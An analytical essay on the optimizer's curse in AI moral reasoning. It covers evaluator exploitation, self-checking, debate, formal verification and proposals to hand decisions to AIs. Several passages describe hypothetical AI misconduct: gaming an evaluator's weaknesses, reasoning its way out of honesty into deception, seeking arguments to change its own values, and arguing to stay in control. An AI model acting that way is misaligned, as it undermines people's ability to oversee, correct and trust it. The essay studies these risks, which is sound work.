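Whether an AI is protected from the optimizer's curse by considering only a few arguments depends on how it learned to ignore the rest. If its training rewarded arguments that seemed convincing, the first argument it writes may already resemble the winner of a long search. If its training rewarded arguments that survived checking, its typical argument is actually stronger, which doesn't make the AI overestimate it more. The number of arguments an AI writes down is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it has selected them.

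### Whether judgement keeps up with the search

In a comment on Ngo's post, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that produces English sentences, which a person rates from 1 to 100 for how good and useful they seem. The AI's only goal is to get the highest rating for its next sentence, and everything inside it works as planned. It is useful because it finds sentences with higher ratings than a person could, so it must be searching harder than people do. Human judgement evolved among people trying to persuade each other, so Yudkowsky expects it to withstand roughly that much pressure and to fail under a sufficiently stronger search.

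He doesn't claim to know how it would break. He compares the failure to Rowhammer, an attack in which a program writes to one part of a computer's memory so often that it changes a neighbouring part that should be protected. Someone who had never heard of the attack could read the code and not see why it would work.

Ngo saw some merit in the theory that explicit reasoning evolved mainly to win arguments. Yudkowsky replied that people must be able to recognize a new kind of good argument before anyone can gain by producing it, and that people could not have built a spaceship if their standards for judging arguments had been arbitrary. Ngo clarified that he thought listeners were also trying to tell correct arguments from incorrect ones. On both accounts, human judgement could be fairly reliable for the arguments people normally meet and still fail on stranger ones.

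Ngo agreed that there is a limit, and gave it as one reason to value debate between AI systems. He hopes debate will let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments than they can now. He expects this to fail at some point too, but hopes that by then debate will have helped people find a better way to align AI, or make it act on the values they intend. He said he had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified.

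Another commenter doubted that debate suits moral questions. In the board game Go, people know the rules and can score a finished game, so they need a computer only to search through the huge number of possible games. For debate to help in the same way, people would already have to know the rules of good moral argument. If their judgement has weaknesses, a search for winning arguments will also find arguments that exploit them.

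Yudkowsky gives a good reason to think that a limit exists, but not that it is close. When Gao and colleagues used imperfect scorers to select answers, the answers' true quality fell only slowly after its peak.

How fast an AI's judgement must improve as it considers more arguments depends on how its errors are distributed. The table starts with an AI that considers 100 arguments and shows how large its errors can be, as that number grows, if it is not to overrate its favourite by more. The bell-curve figures assume that true force and error start with equal standard deviations. The heavy-tailed figures assume that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, and show how much errors must shrink overall to keep the largest one the same size.

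| Arguments considered | Bell-curve errors, as a share of their original size | Heavy-tailed errors, as a share of their original size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 76% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 66% | 5% |

With bell-curve errors, the AI can search 10,000 times as widely if it makes its errors a third smaller. Its favourite argument would then have a true force of about 4.1 instead of 1.8. With heavy-tailed errors, it would have to shrink them to less than a twentieth of their size. It is therefore easy for the AI to make the second premise false if its errors follow a bell curve, but hard if they are heavy-tailed. Nobody has measured how heavy the tails of an AI's errors about moral arguments are.

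In *Dialogue*, the AI safety researcher Davidad argues that sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models came to understand what it means to be good, instead of merely mirroring human values. He says this fits his earlier belief that an AI better than people in all cognitive domains would also be better at morality. But sensible answers to ordinary moral questions are evidence about an AI's typical errors, and much weaker evidence about how it would judge the strangest of a million arguments.

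### When one mind searches and judges

In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, a powerful AI searches for arguments and a weaker person judges them. An AI that reflects on its own values does both. Its judgement may improve along with its search, and no outsider is trying to fool it. This makes reflection less dangerous than a contest between an AI and a human judge.

The optimizer's curse applies even when nobody intends to deceive, as when a student picks the most convincing of her own twenty explanations for the fall of Rome. An AI that checks its own arguments also loses the protection of a second reader, because if it overlooks a gap while writing, it may well overlook it again while checking. Zhou and colleagues found that AI checkers have more trouble catching the mistakes of stronger writers, so a more capable AI may judge better but also make subtler errors.

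The AI could run copies of itself that argue against each other. If both sides search equally hard, some of the overstatement cancels, as it does in other debates. The copies would still share any blind spot that came from their training.

Training could also strengthen an AI's judgement in some subjects and not others. When an AI convinces itself that a false proof or a faulty program is correct, its developers can mark the answer wrong, and further training makes that kind of mistake less likely. Developers rarely have a known answer to check a moral argument against, so an AI might learn to resist its own persuasive mistakes in mathematics while remaining vulnerable to them in ethics.

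### A search that a computer can check

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

- **The statement is right.** It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
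- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in the code with the one in Mathlib and found an exact match.
- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Mint reports that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. People also ran the checks on an inert copy of the files, so malicious code in the originals could not interfere. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version of Lean's checker is unlikely to be in another. It adds that the checker follows rules literally, which is very different from the statistical, fuzzy way Claude found the proof.

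People only have to judge whether a short statement means what they think it means. The checkers verify the proof, so nobody has to find it convincing. An AI can safely try any number of proofs, because the bad ones do not pass.

A computer could also check whether a moral conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises are true. Suppose a valid argument has four independent premises, and the AI gives each a 95 percent probability of being true. The probability that all four are true is then 81 percent. If the AI should have given each premise only 85 percent, the probability would be 52 percent. An AI that searches through valid arguments for the most plausible premises will tend to keep premises that it overrates.

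*Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* suggests that AI may soon produce good new proofs in the parts of moral philosophy that allow them. It predicts less progress elsewhere, because it is hard to train AI to do philosophy. Training could even do harm by making AI better at persuading people of incorrect positions. In a later post, the same writer describes how this might happen if developers train an AI on professional philosophers' ratings of its arguments. The AI would learn to write what philosophers find persuasive. The writer suggests penalizing the AI whenever it wins approval for a provably wrong answer, but doubts that this would work. The penalty would also leave open how the AI behaves when nobody can prove the answer.

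The philosopher Timothy Williamson's view of his subject suggests more optimism. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) summarizes him as holding that philosophy is a science, that its methods are not fundamentally different from those of sciences like mathematics or biology, and that it advances through many small contributions. If he is right, an AI that could do the other sciences should also be able to do philosophy, with many copies working on separate parts of a problem.

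The post contrasts this with the view of Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and philosophy, who thinks people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works and is suspicious of assuming that the same AI methods would suit both. The post tentatively favours this view. A commenter adds that mathematics and science have at least imperfect formal models of good reasoning, while philosophy has nothing comparable. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* similarly describes the lack of a workable definition of good philosophy as the main obstacle to automating it.

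Even if Williamson is right that philosophy is a science, a wide search is safe only if mistakes also come to light quickly. Another commenter on the post observes that contradictions are harder to notice in philosophy than in mathematics, and that there is often no real-world feedback to expose a wrong answer. If philosophy advances through many small contributions, as Williamson suggests, it would also be easier to put huge numbers of AI copies to work on it, which would widen the search further.

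### Wanting the truth or wanting to be convinced

An AI can use its own ratings without making a high rating its goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, illustrates the difference with two imaginary children. One wants to work hard and behave well, while the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. As the second child gets smarter, he looks for weaknesses in his idea of how his mother judges him, which the first child has no reason to do. The second child might eventually find that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, gets a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

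Turner concludes that developers should not build an AI that searches for whatever plan an evaluator rates highest, even if the evaluator is part of the AI. Such a search exposes the AI to the full optimizer's curse, because it is looking for the evaluator's mistakes. Accepting any plan rated above a high threshold would not solve this, since bad plans can pass too. He is about 95 percent confident that developers will not train an evaluator that is secure against an AI of equal ability, and about 90 percent confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter.

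The foundation's AI could likewise aim either to find out what is morally right or to reach whatever conclusion its own judgement rates highest. An AI with the first aim will treat evidence that an argument exploits one of its weaknesses as a reason to distrust the argument, while an AI with the second has a reason to keep it. So Turner's case counts strongly against building the second kind of AI, but the first kind still thinks up arguments, rates them and favours the ones with high ratings. Turner accepts that ordinary choices carry a mild version of the curse. For example, he might reject a good research project because he was grumpy when he considered it, but he doesn't expect that mistake to be fatal.

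If the AI is considering a single claim, it can weigh every argument it has found instead of relying on the most convincing one. This is harder when it has to choose between rival moral theories, each with its own supporting arguments.

### Whether foresight is enough

A commenter on Turner's work argues that a reflective agent would avoid this problem by considering the consequences of its method for choosing plans, as well as the consequences of each plan. It would see that rating every possible plan and taking the top one leads to a plan that its evaluator overrates, and would pick a better method. The commenter suggests that future language models might understand this after reading an article about the optimizer's curse.

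That answers the objection that a capable AI would fall for the curse out of ignorance. But to correct its confidence, the AI also needs some idea of how large its errors are, and like the columnist with her exotic arguments, it can't learn this from its ratings alone. Suppose it rates 1,000 arguments for different claims, each claim starting at even odds, and the ratings follow a bell curve with a variance of 10. The AI should give the claim with the highest-rated argument a credence of 74 percent if a tenth of that variance comes from differences in the arguments' true force, and should be nearly certain of it if nine tenths does.

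An AI that is 50 percent sure that its judgement is good should report a credence of about 87 percent. If it is 90 percent sure, it should report about 97 percent. Allowing for its own errors in this way therefore works on average if the AI's doubts about itself are well founded, even when it doesn't know the exact size of those errors. But its moral judgement may be about equally good from one argument to the next. In that case, an AI that overestimates its judgement will be overconfident repeatedly, and its mistakes will not cancel out.

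Smith and Winkler's remedy relies on a prior and on estimates of reliability. Turner adds that a very wide search will find any flaws in either.

The AI could also search less, but to choose a sensible stopping point it would again need to know what kind of errors it makes.

A more capable AI could learn something from Scott Alexander's test by checking whether separate runs of itself become nearly certain of incompatible moral theories. If they all agree, they may be right, or they may share a mistake. The AI could also measure its reliability on mathematics or forecasts, where answers eventually become available, but it would have to guess whether the result applies to ethics. Foreseeing that it could be misled can therefore justify caution, but the AI would find it harder to work out how confident to be.

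### Acting on the conclusion

An AI can reach a bad conclusion without acting on it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, thinks developers should focus on AIs that follow instructions, rather than AIs that reflect without limit and then reshape the world to fit their conclusions. The concepts in an AI's instructions then need to withstand only as much optimization as the AI will apply to them. Carlsmith expects it to help if the AI behaves honestly without trying to maximize honesty, because maximizing tends to push a concept into strange borderline cases.

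He also thinks civilization can survive many philosophical mistakes. People disagree about whether some remark was dishonest, for example, and this does little lasting harm. The gravest mistakes are those that permanently put civilization on the wrong path. It doesn't take sophisticated philosophy to see that the most obvious ways an AI could do this, such as killing everyone, are wrong.

This is a good reply to the claim that an AI's values must survive unlimited reflection before it is safe to use. It is weaker if the AI can reason its way out of following instructions. Carlsmith himself mentions an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that honesty is misguided or outweighed, and begins to deceive people. He also worries about manipulation, since an AI that advises people will have to judge what counts as manipulation in cases those people cannot understand.

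Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine moral arguments that could change an AI's values in this way. They ask the reader to imagine believing that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learning that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true, but the reader no longer has a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, people likewise have no good reason to trust their moral beliefs, because natural selection shaped those beliefs and does not track moral truth. Some versions apply only to certain values, such as favouring one's own species, and others apply to all of morality.

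Even a bad argument could change an AI's values, so Dale and Saad's case does not depend on these arguments being sound. They doubt that developers could hide such arguments from a capable AI, which might find them online or work them out. If it noticed the attempt to hide them, it might even conclude that they were good. Training it to accept only some of them is also risky. An AI that learns to reject prejudice against animals because that prejudice has tribal origins might go on to dismiss the special importance of friends and family for the same reason.

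An AI could also choose which arguments to look for. Dale and Saad describe an AI that would prefer different values, perhaps because they would be easier to satisfy, and seeks out the debunking arguments most likely to give it those values. A long series of changes to an AI's values might also have a terrible result, even if each change were acceptable alone.

They conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little. A safe AI could become dangerous if it responded wrongly to a debunking argument, and responding correctly would not be enough to make a dangerous AI safe. If the AI misses an improvement to its values, people can make it later, as long as they are still able to correct the AI.

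One proposed safeguard is a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which acts only when most or all members agree. Suppose each of three members falls for one bad argument in ten. If their errors are independent, a bad argument has a one in a thousand chance of fooling all three. But if they consider a thousand bad arguments, the chance that at least one fools all three is 63 percent. Members built from the same model would probably share errors, which would raise that chance. A parliament therefore needs a limit on how many proposals it considers, as well as members who disagree.

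### Advice from a friendly but mistaken AI

Even if people stay in charge, an AI's conclusions can still affect what happens, because the AI can persuade them. The later post on training AI in philosophy describes a hypothetical AI that is extremely persuasive and sincerely wants to help, but has reached badly mistaken ethical principles. Its advice could permanently set people on the wrong path.

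Wei Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) makes a broader case for worry. A good long-term future seems to require correct answers to many hard philosophical questions. People could try to answer them before building advanced AI, learn enough about philosophical reasoning to program it into an AI, or have an AI learn philosophy from them. They could also pause technological progress for a long period of reflection, or build AIs that accept correction and protect humanity while people work on the answers. Wei Dai thinks something could easily go wrong in each case.

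A commenter on the post was most optimistic about AIs that accept correction, because careful overseers would tell such an AI not to corrupt their values, and it could hold back risky questions until it understood the danger better. Wei Dai replied that even cautious people may not know how to be cautious, and that the AI's questions could change their values. The two also disagreed about whether AI would widen the gap between technological and philosophical progress. Wei Dai expected companies to invest more in technical ability. The commenter thought the gap might shrink, because people are barely capable of philosophy, which leaves AI more room to improve on them.

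A commenter in a related discussion suggested dividing the work among AI systems. Some would do philosophical research without acting on it, others would use the research to advise human institutions, and others would only follow instructions. This would stop the research systems from acting directly on a bad argument, but people would still have to decide which of their arguments to believe. The arrangement therefore depends on how well people can resist the most persuasive ones.

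### The case for handing over decisions

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions and change their values through careful moral reflection. The pseudonymous blogger expects AIs to become wiser, more virtuous and faster than people. Nearly all past societies made terrible moral mistakes, and ours probably does too. If AIs only gave advice, people might ignore the advice they most needed, such as advice about the suffering of wild animals.

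Bentham's Bulldog says that trusting whatever an AI concludes after unlimited reflection could be disastrous. The proposal instead requires AIs to show first that they are aligned, intelligent, coherent, good at philosophy, willing to keep revising their values, and successful at less important decisions. They would then pursue what is objectively best, if there is such a thing, or else a reasonable compromise between human values.

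The optimizer's curse does not by itself defeat this proposal. An AI can overrate its favourite moral argument and still choose better than a person would. Bentham's Bulldog stresses that a handover only has to beat the alternative. Human values will also change, often for reasons unrelated to good arguments, and preserving today's values forever could be as bad as preserving those of the ancient Egyptians would have been.

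It is hard to know when an AI has become good enough at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better than the best people in the field, and testing the AIs on philosophical questions. But philosophers may rate a mistaken argument highly because it is persuasive. The proposal would also require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan. That would catch errors peculiar to one company's AI, but not those that come from similar training data or methods.

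The estimate of what is at stake is also suspect. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise between moral views would achieve less than 10 percent of the best possible future's value, and that a future without moral guidance would achieve less than 10 percent of that. If so, and if a failed handover were worthless, a 1 percent chance of the best future would be enough to justify a handover. But these are guesses about the distant future, so the errors may be very large. A failed handover could also be much worse than worthless. The essay notes that a future ideal under one theory of population ethics might be actively bad under another.

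Bentham's Bulldog would ideally make an early handover reversible, through a legal process that lets people take back control. People might then have to use that process against the advice of an AI that could argue very well for staying in charge.
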